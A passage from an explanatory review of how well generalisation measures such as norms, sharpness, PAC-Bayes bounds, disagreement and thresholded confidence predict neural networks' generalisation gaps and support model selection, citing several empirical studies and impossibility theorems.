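All 24 measures, including those that did well on average, had a robust sign-error of 100%. This means each had at least one environment in which it predicted the wrong direction for every usable pair. But the pattern of failures differed between hyperparameters.

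Most measures correctly predicted that the generalisation gap would shrink as the training set grew. Dividing by the square root of the training-set size helps, because even a constant divided by that number would make the right prediction. But the rest of the formula can grow faster than the square root, and some measures based on Frobenius norms did rise with more data, mostly in shallow, narrow networks. The worst-case search found this kind of failure automatically, after Nagarajan and Kolter had found it in an experiment designed to look for it.

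Every measure failed completely in at least one depth environment, and many failed in most of them. A few PAC-Bayesian measures did better. Magnitude-aware flatness predicted the effect of going from three blocks to four well, but failed from four to five. Almost all of its failures occurred on CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted heavily.

For width, the robust sign-error was close to 100% for every measure, but this was calculated from the small share of environments that passed the filter.

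When the learning rate varied, norm-based measures did better than the others. This partly offsets their poor results in 2019, but it doesn't show that changing the norm directly would change the generalisation gap.

Results on SVHN alone were much better. Every measure still failed completely in at least one environment, but many had a low sign-error in 90% of environments. The path norm made no mistakes in any depth environment. One PAC-Bayesian measure had a sign-error above 1% in only ten depth environments, all with wide networks, low learning rates and 6,250 training images. Such a specific result is more useful than an overall verdict on the measure, because researchers can use it to choose which networks to study next.

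The path norm and flatness did well on average in both the 2019 comparison by Jiang and colleagues and the later one by Dziugaite and colleagues, and spectral measures did badly in both. The studies disagree about depth on CIFAR-10, where Jiang and colleagues found several good measures and Dziugaite and colleagues found none that did much better on average than a coin flip. Most of the 2019 networks used dropout and none of the later ones did, so the results may differ because the studies tested different kinds of network.

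### One line for every configuration

Ranking pairs does not test whether a measure can predict the size of the gap. To test this, Dziugaite and colleagues fitted an affine map, ĝ = aC + b, with the same a and b for all 1,000 configurations. They chose a and b to minimise the squared error in the worst configuration rather than the average squared error.

The baseline is a constant prediction (a = 0). If the gaps ran from 5 to 45 points, the best constant would be 25, with a worst error of 20 points. A useful measure should give a smaller worst error.

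Many measures beat the constant. PAC-Bayesian flatness and the path norm were among the best, and the ranking of the measures changed little when the experimenters grouped the configurations into larger environments. The measures differed more in their worst-case errors than in their average errors, which were almost the same.

This is evidence that the measures carry some information over between configurations, but the standard is low. The constant is one of the possible lines, so a measure can never do worse than the constant on the configurations used for fitting. Because the line is fitted to the measured gaps of those same configurations, the result shows how well a single line could describe the known networks, not how well it would predict new ones.

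### Average or worst case?

It is reasonable to judge an explanation of generalisation by its worst case. If, according to a theory, a certain norm controls the generalisation gap, a clear failure in ordinary training is evidence against the theory, however many other cases it gets right. Zhang and Louis likewise want anyone developing a new measure to check explicitly whether small changes in training disrupt it.

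The standard can be met. A measure equal to the true gap plus independent noise of 2 points would rank about 24% of pairs in the wrong order when the true gaps differ by 2 points, and fewer when they differ by more. It would almost never misorder every pair in an environment. A robust sign-error of 100% is therefore evidence of a systematic mistake.

But the worst case depends heavily on how finely the data is divided. Dziugaite and colleagues also tried merging all environments that involve the same change, such as every comparison between depths of 2 and 3. On the same networks, magnitude-aware flatness and the path norm divided by the output margin then had worst-case sign-errors far below 100%. Merging can hide real failures, as they warn, but when the data is divided into thousands of environments, a single failure can give a measure that is nearly always right the same worst-case score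 as one that is nearly always wrong.

Similarly, in the support vector example, a measure that had to predict generalisation under every possible intervention could not use the length of the weight vector, even though that length is informative whenever the usual training rule sets it. Dziugaite and colleagues accept this and require robustness only over a chosen family of environments. A measure's score can then depend as much on which environments are chosen as on the measure itself.

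An average may be more relevant for choosing between networks in practice, provided that the pool resembles the networks being considered. Someone who makes a hundred such choices may accept five bad ones, but a hospital that makes only one may not be willing to risk a bad choice, and it can't tell from the average whether its network is among the exceptions. Dziugaite and colleagues report the 90th percentile alongside the average and the maximum. It is a useful compromise because it separates measures that fail rarely from those that fail often.

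## Do the correlations survive a change of optimiser, dataset or architecture?

Dziugaite and colleagues trained all their networks with the same optimiser. Like Jiang and colleagues, they used fairly small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Later studies changed the optimiser, compared datasets of different difficulty and tested transformers, and found that many of the correlations weakened, vanished or reversed.

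### Changing the optimiser

In their position paper *Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, Zhang and Louis (2025) call a measure fragile if a small change in training greatly alters it but barely affects test error. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, on between 100 and 50,000 images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes. They used either SGD with momentum or Adam, a variant of SGD that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. The three cases below had similar test errors but different path norms.

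| Optimiser | Learning rate | Path norm, approximate starting value | As the training set grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 0.01 | 100,000 | Falls steadily |
| Adam | 0.01 | 0.1 | Changes direction |
| Adam | 0.001 | 100,000 to 1 million | Falls by four orders of magnitude |

These values are already divided by the square root of the number of images, which alone would lower the measure by a factor of 22 over this range.

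Changing the learning rate can also reverse how a measure responds to harder data. As Zhang and Louis randomised more of the labels in a set of 10,000 images, the path norm fell when they trained with SGD at a learning rate of 0.001 but rose at 0.1.

Linear regression provides one possible explanation for why the same norm can follow different trends under different training procedures. When there are more weights than examples, many weight vectors fit the data, and the training procedure determines which one we get. Suppose it picks the vector with the smallest ℓp norm, (Σ|wᵢ|^p)^(1/p), and we then measure that vector's ℓ1.5 norm. As the training set grows, the measured norm keeps changing in one direction if p = 2 but levels off if p = 1.5. Nobody has shown that this is what happens in ResNet-50.

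### Drift after the network has stopped improving

Some measures keep changing after training accuracy reaches 100%, and how they change can depend on the optimiser. Cross-entropy can still fall if the network's scores grow, so the weights may keep growing while its predictions barely change. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.01, ResNet-50 fitted every training image after about 114 passes through the data, and its path norm continued to rise. With SGD at the same learning rate, it took 27 passes, and the path norm then slowly declined. The Frobenius norm and the distance from initialisation also kept growing with Adam but levelled off with SGD. The inverse output margin settled with both optimisers.

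Zhang and Louis also constructed an extreme case using normalisation layers, which cancel the scale of the weights before them. Multiplying those weights by c leaves the network's outputs unchanged but divides the gradient by c, so a training step has the same effect on the function only if the learning rate is c² times as large. They prove that one can therefore replace a fixed learning rate with an exponentially growing one, adjust the weight decay to match, and get exactly the same function at every step. After t steps, the weights are α^(−t) times as large as with the fixed rate, where α is a constant below 1. With α = 0.9999, they are 22,000 times as large after 100,000 steps.

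In an experiment of this kind on MNIST, the path norm and the PAC-Bayes measures rose by many orders of magnitude while test error barely changed. This is a serious problem for measures computed from raw weights. It is less serious for those in the 2019 comparison, because Jiang and colleagues merged batch normalisation into the neighbouring weights, which cancels the growth.

### How much do equally good networks differ?

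Zhang and Louis measured fragility by taking pairs of networks whose test errors were within 1 percentage point and calculating the median of |ln C − ln C′|, where C and C′ are a measure's values for the two networks. A score of 0.69 means the measure typically differs by a factor of two. They used two datasets and three architectures, and varied the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.1, the optimiser, the stopping rule and the random seed. The table gives the median score over the six combinations of dataset and architecture.

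| Measure | Score | Typical factor between equally good networks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 0 | 1 |
| PAC-Bayes, magnitude-aware | 0.084 | 1.09 |
| Inverse output margin | 0.207 | 1.23 |
| PAC-Bayes | 0.516 | 1.7 |
| Frobenius norm | 0.895 | 2.4 |
| Path norm | 1.073 | 2.9 |
| Distance from initialisation | 1.405 | 4.1 |
| Product of spectral norms | 65.5 | about 10²⁸ |

For many measures, changes of hyperparameters caused much more of this variation than changes of random seed.

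The scores are easy to misread, however. Taking the square root of a measure halves its score without changing how it ranks networks. A product over many layers will also look unstable, because the variation in each layer multiplies. The spectral product's score of 53.8 for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 is a factor of only about three per layer. The score also does not show how much a measure varies between networks with different errors, so a factor of 1.7 could be harmless or could make the measure useless. The number of weights gets a perfect score but predicts generalisation poorly, and Zhang and Louis themselves treat stability as necessary but not sufficient.

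### A measure that is the same for easy and hard data

The PAC-Bayes measure in the table is less sensitive to the optimiser than the path norm, but in one experiment it barely differed between datasets with different test errors. Zhang and Louis trained ResNet-50 with the same settings on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Test error was lowest on MNIST and highest on CIFAR-10, and it fell fastest on MNIST as the training set grew. The PAC-Bayes measure had nearly the same value and slope on all three. A single fitted line cannot predict the gap on two datasets that have the same value of the measure but different gaps.

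A bound can be tight even when the divergence it uses to measure complexity barely changes with the size of the training set. Lotfi and colleagues (2022) compress a network and bound the error of the compressed version, which gives some of the tightest bounds available. Zhang and Louis split such a bound into the compressed network's training error and a complexity term based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the divergence stayed almost flat as the training set grew. The bound was tight mainly because the compressed network already made many training errors, and its training error rose towards its test error with more data.

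### The probability that random weights fit the data

As a contrast, Zhang and Louis use a bound from *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020), which Louis wrote with Valle-Pérez. Let P(S) be the probability that a network with random weights classifies all n examples in the training set S correctly. This is called the marginal likelihood. Now imagine drawing random weights again and again until they fit every example, and let ε be the true error of the resulting classifier. For two classes,

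−ln(1 − ε) < [ln(1/P(S)) + ln n + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ)] / (n − 1),

with probability at least 1 − δ over the training set and, given that set, at least 1 − γ over the random weights.

If n = 10,000 and δ = γ = 0.05, the last three terms in the numerator add up to only about 15. With P(S) = e⁻¹⁵⁰⁰, the bound on ε is 14%. Sampling can't estimate such a small probability, so researchers treat the network as infinitely wide. Its outputs under random weights then follow a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions for which good approximations of P(S) exist.

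The bound tracks the difficulty of the data because random weights produce some labellings more often than others. There are 2ⁿ ways to label n images with two classes, and their probabilities add up to 1, so the average labelling has probability 2⁻ⁿ. A random labelling seldom has a much higher probability. For n = 10,000, that gives a bound of 50%, which is the error rate of guessing. Labels that follow a simple pattern are far more probable, so the bound is lower.

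Zhang and Louis checked this by shuffling the pixels of MNIST images divided into two classes. Applying the same shuffle to every image makes no difference to a fully connected network, since its architecture does not depend on which pixels are neighbours, but it makes the task harder for ResNet-50. Shuffling each image randomly and independently destroys the pattern for both networks. The ranges below cover two optimisers and two rules for when to stop training.

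| Network | Shuffle | Test error (%) | Marginal-likelihood bound (%) | Path norm | PAC-Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | None | 3.1–3.4 | 14.2 | 0.08–0.38 | 1.2–1.5 |
| Fully connected | Same for all | 3.2–3.4 | 14.2 | 0.08–0.31 | 1.2–1.6 |
| Fully connected | Independent | 48.8–49.8 | 53.2 | 0.11–6.6 | 1.8–2.4 |
| ResNet-50 | None | 1.4–2.5 | 10.1 | 0.02–2,980 | 4.4–15.4 |
| ResNet-50 | Same for all | 4.1–6.0 | 17.0 | 0.02–3,375 | 3.9–13.5 |
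| ResNet-50 | Independent | 43.7–46.0 | 50.4 | 0.08–117 | 4.1–13.8 |

The bound changes only when the task changes. For ResNet-50, the other two measures depend far more on the optimiser than on whether the images contain any pattern.

The bound is stable under a change of optimiser only because it is calculated from the architecture, the distribution of the random weights and the training data, none of which depends on the optimiser. They don't depend on the learning rate either, so the bound cannot help anyone choose one. Of the seven hyperparameters varied in the 2019 pool of Jiang and colleagues, only depth and width could have affected the bound, so its Ψ could not have exceeded 2/7, or 0.29.

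The calculation also cannot reflect feature learning, because an infinitely wide network of this kind has fixed features, while a real one can learn new features and outperform it. The calculation leaves out data augmentation too.

Strictly, the guarantee covers networks whose random weights happen to fit the training data, not networks trained with SGD. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) reports that, across a range of architectures and datasets, the probability that SGD arrives at a particular function correlates very well with the probability that random weights produce it, given that those weights fit the training data. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) reports similar agreement on small Boolean functions but also discusses possible signs that SGD sometimes diverges from random sampling.

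### Sharpness in transformers

Most of the good results for sharpness come from convolutional networks on small images. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested sharpness on transformers, mostly as a predictor of test error. They used adaptive sharpness, which limits each weight's change in proportion to its size, and compared only networks with the same architecture and training images, which should have made prediction easier.

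| Networks | Number | Relation between sharpness and test error |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers trained on ImageNet | 56 | Close to zero or negative |
| CLIP, an image and text model, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 72 | No useful relation on ImageNet; negative on sketches and other unfamiliar images |
| BERT, a language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another | 50 | τ of at most 0.04 |
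| Residual networks, CIFAR-10 | up to 200 | Strong within groups trained in the same way, weak or negative overall |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | up to 200 | No strong positive correlation even within groups; τ as low as −0.68 |

For the ImageNet transformers, whose test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation between sharpness and test error was consistently negative when the experimenters used each network's raw scores, meaning that flatter networks tended to make more errors. When they rescaled the scores to a standard size, sharpness separated networks trained with dropout or a similar technique from the rest, but the two groups did not differ consistently in test error.

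The BERT result on ordinary test sentences means little, since the networks differed only in their random seed and were almost equally accurate. But sharpness was no better a predictor on a harder set of sentences, where the networks' error rates ranged from 45% to 95%.

The learning rate could explain the result for CLIP. Fine-tuning with a higher rate tends to produce flatter networks, but it also changes more of the features that CLIP learned from a much larger dataset, and those features help with unfamiliar images.

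Unlike the networks in earlier studies, the ImageNet networks are transformers, have far more training data, and do not fit all of it. The CIFAR-10 experiment removed the last two differences by using a small dataset and only networks with at most 1% training error. Sharpness still failed to predict generalisation for transformers, so large datasets and unfinished training cannot fully explain the failure.

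There may not be one right definition of sharpness. Andriushchenko and colleagues show this with a linear model in which each coefficient in β is the product of two weights. With a suitable scaling, average sharpness equals the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and worst-case sharpness equals the largest of them. β = (1, 0, 0, 0) is then flatter on average than β = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) (1 against 2), but sharper in the worst case (1 against 0.5). Average sharpness predicts the generalisation gap better on data where only a few inputs affect the true output, and worst-case sharpness predicts it better where all of them do.

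### Attempts to rescue sharpness

Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, blame the way researchers measure sharpness in attention layers. Such a layer compares two parts of the input, zᵢ and zⱼ, by computing zᵢW_Q W_Kᵀzⱼᵀ. For any invertible matrix A, replacing W_Q with W_Q A and W_K with W_K(A⁻¹)ᵀ leaves the result unchanged, because A and A⁻¹ cancel. Adaptive sharpness corrects for rescaling individual weights, but not for transformations that mix them. For example, if W_Q and W_K are both the 2 × 2 identity matrix, adaptive sharpness allows no change to the zeros. Rotating both matrices by 45 degrees leaves the function unchanged but gives every entry a size of 0.71, so all of them can change.

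Their solution, geodesic sharpness, treats all weights related by such a transformation as a single point and moves between points along curved paths. Approximating these paths with straight lines gives the older adaptive measures. Da Silva and colleagues report that the curved paths are essential, and that geodesic sharpness correlates more strongly with generalisation than any earlier measure they know of, on both large vision transformers and language models.

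Work from 2026 is less decisive. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) reports that a measure related to sharpness tracks generalisation across optimisers, batch sizes and learning rates, while ordinary sharpness does not. Its experiments used only MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the measure is exactly invariant in theory but not as estimated in practice. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives guarantees for transformers whose training loss, sharpness and weight norm are all low. Rescaling that lowers sharpness often raises the norm, so the combination is harder to manipulate than sharpness alone.

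### What do we know about language models?

Developers often train large language models on each piece of text only about once. Each batch is then new to the model, so the loss recorded just before each update estimates the loss on fresh text from the same source. If there are few duplicates, the gap between training and test loss is close to zero during most of the run, which leaves little for a generalisation measure to predict. The gap matters again when developers fine-tune the model with repeated passes over a small dataset.

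Language models usually keep a substantial training error, even after repeated passes over the data. *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics* tests the measures in this setting, on 360 transformers that translate German into English. The models were trained on between 160,000 and 2.56 million sentence pairs, with various learning rates, widths and depths. The experimenters scored translations with BLEU, which compares them with human translations, and defined the gap as training BLEU minus test BLEU.

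During training, most norms, margins and PAC-Bayes measures rose and fell with the generalisation gap, as in image classifiers. But they predicted test quality poorly, and many ranked the models in the opposite order. One cannot simply reverse the norms' predictions, because the correlation had the other sign in the studies of image classifiers. The spectral shape measures related to α predicted quality better. Depth was of little use as a predictor, since models with four and eight layers translated about equally well.

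The same study also examined 51 downloaded language models, including BERT and GPT-2, and Wilson and colleagues have since tested Pythia and Qwen3.5 models. Both studies compared the measures with model quality, not with the generalisation gap. So the evidence that norms, margins or sharpness predict the gap still comes mainly from image classifiers and from small or fine-tuned language models.

### Why no bound can be tight everywhere

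One might hope for a better formula that works on every dataset. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, prove that this is impossible under the following assumptions:

- The formula uses only the trained classifier h, the training set S and the class of functions that the network can represent. It has no information about the training algorithm.
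- The class has VC dimension d, and there are at most d/2 training examples. In other words, the network could fit any labelling of some set of inputs at least twice as large as its training set.
- The formula has to work for every algorithm that fits the training data and for every labelling that the class can represent, however unnatural.

For at least one of two kinds of algorithm, any such formula must then be wrong by at least about (d − n)/(4d) in roughly half of the cases, where n is the number of training examples. When n = d/2, this minimum error is about 12.5 percentage points.

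For example, suppose there are 100,000 images, half of them in the training set, and the trained classifier labels all 50,000 training images correctly. If it also labels the other 50,000 correctly, its true error over all the images is 0. If the labels of those other images are coin flips, it gets about half of them wrong and its true error is about 25%. The formula returns the same number in both cases because the classifier and the training set are the same. Even the best compromise, 12.5%, is off by about 12.5 points in each case.

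Gastpar and colleagues argue that this theorem covers norm, sharpness and PAC-Bayes flatness bounds when they are applied to large networks. They acknowledge that other researchers dispute this, or do not think it important that a bound be tight everywhere.

Knowing the algorithm helps only partly. A second theorem shows that if an algorithm learns some functions well, and their training sets are hard to distinguish from those of functions it cannot learn, no formula can reliably detect when it has succeeded. One example uses parity functions, whose label depends on whether a chosen set of input bits contains an odd number of 1s. Two different parity functions disagree on half of all inputs, so a learner that picks a parity function is either perfect or no better than guessing. In a version with 11 labels, for learners that favour certain functions, a formula can estimate the error to within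 45 percentage points at most 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

In *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* (2025), Gastpar and colleagues also prove that, for a given collection of data sources, a tight bound exists for any algorithm whose loss is stable enough when several training examples are removed. The theorem does not establish whether SGD on a large network is stable enough.

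The theorems are about estimating the error itself, which is harder than correlating with the gap. All the networks in a pool trained on one dataset face the same true labels, so only one of the two possible worlds is real, and the proof does not rule out a measure that ranks those networks correctly. This does not extend to ranking across arbitrary datasets, where the measure would have the same value in both worlds but the gaps would be 25 points apart. Real images are not labelled by coin flips, and most networks are trained with SGD or a similar optimiser. Gastpar and colleagues accept that sharpness might estimate error well for SGD from random starting weights, even though it cannot do so for every algorithm.

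## Can a measure choose a model as well as a validation set can?

Even a measure that ranks networks perfectly by their generalisation gap can lead someone to choose a less accurate one. A network with 80% training accuracy and 78% test accuracy has a smaller gap than one with 100% and 92%, but it is 14 points less accurate on new images.

*Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics* points out that knowing the training errors and which gap is larger is still not enough to choose the better network. The second network's training error is 20 points lower, so it is the better choice unless its gap is more than 20 points larger. Checking that requires predicting the difference between the gaps in percentage points, but most measures provide only a ranking.

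Another drawback of correlation as a test is that it counts every pair of networks, whereas someone choosing a network needs only the top of the ranking. Suppose a measure ranks ten networks, putting the worst one first and the other nine in the correct order. It gets 36 of the 45 pairs right, so τ is 0.6, but using it to choose a network would select the worst one. If a measure instead put the best network first and the other nine in reverse order, τ would be −0.6, even though the measure would select the best network.

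Regret is the cost of the choice itself. If y is the quantity to minimise, such as test error, the normalised regret is

(y(chosen) − y(best)) / (y(worst) − y(best)).

Normalised regret is 0 for the best candidate and 1 for the worst. If test errors run from 10% to 30%, choosing a network with 13% error gives a regret of 3 percentage points and a normalised regret of 0.15. Normalising makes different sets of candidates comparable, but it hides the size of the regret in percentage points. If the errors run only from 10% to 11%, a normalised regret of 0.15 is a regret of 0.15 percentage points.

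### A test on corrupted images

Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, compared the regret of choosing a model by each measure with the regret of choosing by a validation set. They trained three convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10: a three-layer network, a 32-layer residual network and Network in Network. They varied the optimiser, learning rate, batch size, dropout, weight decay and random seed. For Network in Network, they also varied depth and width.

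They tested the networks on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and on two altered versions. CIFAR-10-C adds corruptions such as noise and blur, while CIFAR-10-P turns each image into a sequence of slightly altered frames. For the altered images, they defined the gap as training accuracy minus accuracy on those images. They set aside a fifth of the original training images as a validation set, and no measure used any test images.

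The 40 measures belong to six families. Two of these, information criteria and calibration measures, were not in the earlier large comparisons. Expected calibration error, one of the calibration measures, groups predictions by confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy. If a network is 90% confident about a group of images but classifies only 80% of them correctly, the difference for that group is 10 percentage points.

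In the first stage, Nakai and colleagues computed the granulated Kendall score Ψ. The table gives its average for each family, first for the gap on ordinary images, then for the gap on CIFAR-10-C.

| Family | Three-layer: ordinary / corrupted | Residual: ordinary / corrupted | Network in Network: ordinary / corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size, loss and other baselines | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.008 / 0.016 | −0.013 / −0.113 |
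| Norms and margins | −0.055 / 0.002 | 0.070 / 0.029 | −0.048 / −0.037 |
| Sharpness | 0.054 / 0.034 | 0.126 / 0.101 | −0.016 / 0.172 |
| Gradients | 0.006 / 0.043 | 0.064 / 0.108 | −0.086 / 0.237 |
| Information criteria | −0.031 / 0.026 | 0.007 / 0.062 | −0.085 / 0.133 |
| Calibration | −0.005 / 0.044 | 0.062 / 0.092 | −0.016 / 0.355 |

Several families of measures that were useless on ordinary images were informative on corrupted ones, but mainly for the Network in Network architecture. The correlations were generally weaker when Nakai and colleagues defined the gap using ordinary test accuracy instead of training accuracy.

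The second stage measured sign-error, the share of pairs of models that a measure puts in the wrong order. For Network in Network on corrupted images, many measures had an average sign-error close to or above 50% when only the learning rate varied, so using one of them to choose a learning rate would be little or no better than guessing. They did better when only weight decay varied.

The third stage used each measure to select one network from each of 26 candidate sets. Each set contained networks of one architecture from one hyperparameter search, judged on one type of altered image. The table shows how close each choice came to the smallest gap.

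| Selection by | Mean normalised regret | 95% interval | Choice among the best fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude-aware sharpness | 0.132 | 0.084–0.188 | 58% |
| Input-gradient norm | 0.135 | 0.088–0.189 | 65% |
| Plain sharpness | 0.144 | 0.097–0.196 | 62% |
| Validation accuracy, ordinary images | 0.178 | 0.111–0.255 | 58% |
| Training cross-entropy | 0.195 | 0.122–0.275 | 50% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.206 | 0.138–0.283 | 42% |
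| Random choice | 0.394 | 0.360–0.426 | 20% |
| Validation loss, ordinary images | 0.435 | 0.302–0.573 | 23% |

The best measures clearly beat random choice. The input-gradient norm is a natural candidate for this task because it measures how fast the loss changes as the pixels change, and the test images have altered pixels.

The evidence that these measures beat validation accuracy is much weaker. The intervals overlap widely, and they are probably too narrow, since they treat the 26 sets as independent even though some share networks. The top measures are the best of 40, so luck may have helped them. The validation images were also unaltered, and accuracy on labelled images with the same corruptions as the test images would have been a stronger comparison.

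Nakai and colleagues included only networks with a training cross-entropy of at most 0.01. They had not fixed this threshold in advance, and removing it reversed some of their comparisons between families. They also caution that they looked for the smallest gap, not the highest accuracy. This should make little difference among the networks they included. Every misclassified training image has a loss of at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so a network with an average loss of 0.01 gets at most 1.4% of its training images wrong, and its gap is almost the same as its error on the altered images. Without the threshold, the network with the smallest gap can be very different from the most accurate one.

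### Choosing language models without test data

*Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics* also tests whether measures that need only the weights can choose a language model. Some of these measures come from fitting a truncated power law, with density proportional to x^(−β)·e^(−λx), to each layer's eigenvalues. Like the power-law exponent α, λ should be smaller in better models.

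Among the 360 translation models, λ was one of the measures that followed translation quality most closely during training. It also correctly ranked models trained on different amounts of data, provided that each had the best learning rate and depth for its amount. Among badly tuned models, the relation between λ and translation quality could reverse. The experimenters had used translation scores to find the best settings, so these measures worked best when much of the model selection had already been done with test data.

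The study also tried to select the best model from each of eight downloaded series. It assumed that larger models in a series were better, so counting the weights should have ranked the models almost perfectly. Measures of spectral shape generally did better than norms, but none had a particularly strong rank correlation.

It is hard to know which measure to trust. Across a grid of 24 small BERT models, λ correctly ranked wider models higher but wrongly ranked shallower ones higher. The distance between the fitted curve and the actual eigenvalues ranked the models correctly by both width and depth.

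### Choosing a model for a new domain

In domain generalisation, a network trains on data from several sources, such as photographs and paintings, and then must classify data from another, such as sketches. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) compares nine training methods and three ways to choose a model: using a validation set from the training domains, leaving out one training domain at a time, and using labelled data from the new domain. It finds that how the model is chosen significantly affects accuracy, and that ordinary training does as well as the eight specialised methods.

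Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, tested many measures on about 12,000 networks from this kind of experiment. The data were rotated digits and two collections of images in different styles or from different sources. The study tested how well the measures predicted the error on the new domain, not the gap, which makes it a more direct test of their use for choosing a model. The last column of the table combines each measure with validation error, using one formula for all datasets.

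| Predictor | Spearman's ρ alone | With validation error |
|---|---|---|
| Validation error on the training domains | 0.712 | – |
| Entropy of predictions on the new domain | 0.734 | 0.777 |
| Entropy of predictions on the training domains | 0.598 | 0.712 |
| Jacobian norm | 0.420 | 0.762 |
| Path norm | 0.39 | 0.699 |
| Sharpness | 0.117 | 0.710 |

Entropy measures how evenly a network spreads its probability across the classes. With two classes, it is 0.69 for probabilities of 50% and 50%, and 0.33 for 90% and 10%. Entropy on the new domain was the only measure in the table that, used alone, beat validation error, and computing it requires unlabelled images from that domain. Its advantage came entirely from the rotated digits, where it scored 0.853 and validation error scored 0.744. On the other two datasets, validation error predicted better, by about 0.07 on each.

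The Jacobian norm was even less consistent, with a correlation of 0.83 on the digits and about zero on the other datasets. Adding sharpness to validation error did not improve the prediction. Vedantam and colleagues also picked the best-correlated version of each measure, so the comparison slightly favours the measures.

### Disagreement between two training runs

Unlabelled images can also provide a direct estimate of the error rate. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (*Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, 2021) trained the same architecture twice on the same data, with different random seeds, and counted how often the two networks gave different answers on new images. With 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images, residual networks that differed only in their starting weights disagreed on 30.7% of new images, and their average test error was 33.7%.

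This is surprising, because two networks with an error rate of 33.7% could disagree on anything from none of the images to 67.4% of them. The explanation depends on calibration. Imagine training a large number of networks, and take all the images with two possible labels for which a share q of the networks answers "cat". The collection of networks is calibrated if a share q of these images really are cats. Two randomly chosen networks then disagree with probability

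q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).

A single network is wrong about a cat with probability 1 − q and about any other image with probability q, so its error rate is also q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q. If q is 0.9, both rates are 18%. In effect, the second network's answers can stand in for the true labels.

Disagreement also tracked small differences between hyperparameter settings, which matters for choosing a model. R² and Kendall's τ were generally above 0.85, but fell to about 0.7 and 0.6 when the networks compared either all used augmentation or all didn't.

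The method fails when the networks make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, a training procedure that produces the same network for every seed gives zero disagreement, however inaccurate that network is. On a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, disagreement between networks pretrained on ImageNet roughly matched their error for most pairs of training and test domains. It did not match for networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or for those trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

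Checking the calibration condition on new data requires labels, and those labels would give the test error directly. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, call the argument circular for this reason. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that calibration got worse on images where the networks disagreed more. It was worse still on CINIC-10, which includes images from another source. Still, test error rose almost linearly with disagreement, so the method seems to work better than its theory explains.

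### Thresholded confidence

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) estimates error on new data using only one network, but it requires a labelled validation set from the original source. Suppose the network gets 120 of 1,000 validation images wrong. The method sets a confidence threshold so that 120 of the validation images fall below it. If 300 of 1,000 unlabelled new images fall below the same threshold, the estimated error rate on the new images is 30%.

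The table gives the average error of these estimates in percentage points. Labelling m random new images gives an estimate off by about 40/√m points on average when the error rate is 50%, which is the hardest case. The last column gives the number of labels needed, by this formula, to match the average error of thresholded confidence.

| Training data and new data | Disagreement | Thresholded confidence | Equivalent number of labels |
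|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, newly collected images | 4.77 | 2.85 | 196 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted images | 6.55 | 3.87 | 106 |
| ImageNet, natural changes | 6.23 | 0.80 | 2,490 |
| ImageNet, corrupted images | 6.32 | 4.89 | 67 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.87 | 1.59 | 630 |
| Living-17, familiar subtypes | 9.87 | 4.21 | 90 |
| Living-17, new subtypes | 23.53 | 11.39 | 12 |
| Nonliving-26, new subtypes | 29.56 | 18.26 | 5 |

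Thresholded confidence was more accurate than disagreement in every row. Both methods did badly when a class contained new subtypes, such as kinds of animal missing from the training images.

Garg and colleagues prove that no method of this kind can always work without assumptions about how the data has changed, because the same unlabelled images could have different true labels, and the network's accuracy depends on those labels. Their experiments kept the network fixed and varied the new data. They show how well the method estimates one network's accuracy, but don't test whether it can pick the better of two networks 1 point apart. Nakai and colleagues did not include thresholded confidence in their comparison.

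### The price of a few labels

| Option | Labels beyond the training set | Other costs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness or input gradients | None | Extra passes through training data | Works for some architectures and settings only |
| Shape of the weight spectrum | None | Fitting a curve to each layer | Can reverse for badly tuned models |
| Disagreement | None | Unlabelled new data and a second training run for each candidate | Shared mistakes |
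| Thresholded confidence | A validation set from the original source | Unlabelled new data | New subtypes |
| Small validation set from the new source | One for each example | Running each candidate on the examples | Sampling error |

Choosing between two networks requires labels only for the validation images on which they give different answers. If they give the same answer, both are right or both are wrong, so the label cannot affect which one scores higher. Suppose two networks have error rates of 10% and 12%. They give different answers on 12% of new images, and on 10% of new images exactly one of them is right. With 1,000 unlabelled images, labelling the 120 or so on which they differ would give a 98% chance of picking the better network. With 100 images, labelling about 12 would give a 74% chance.
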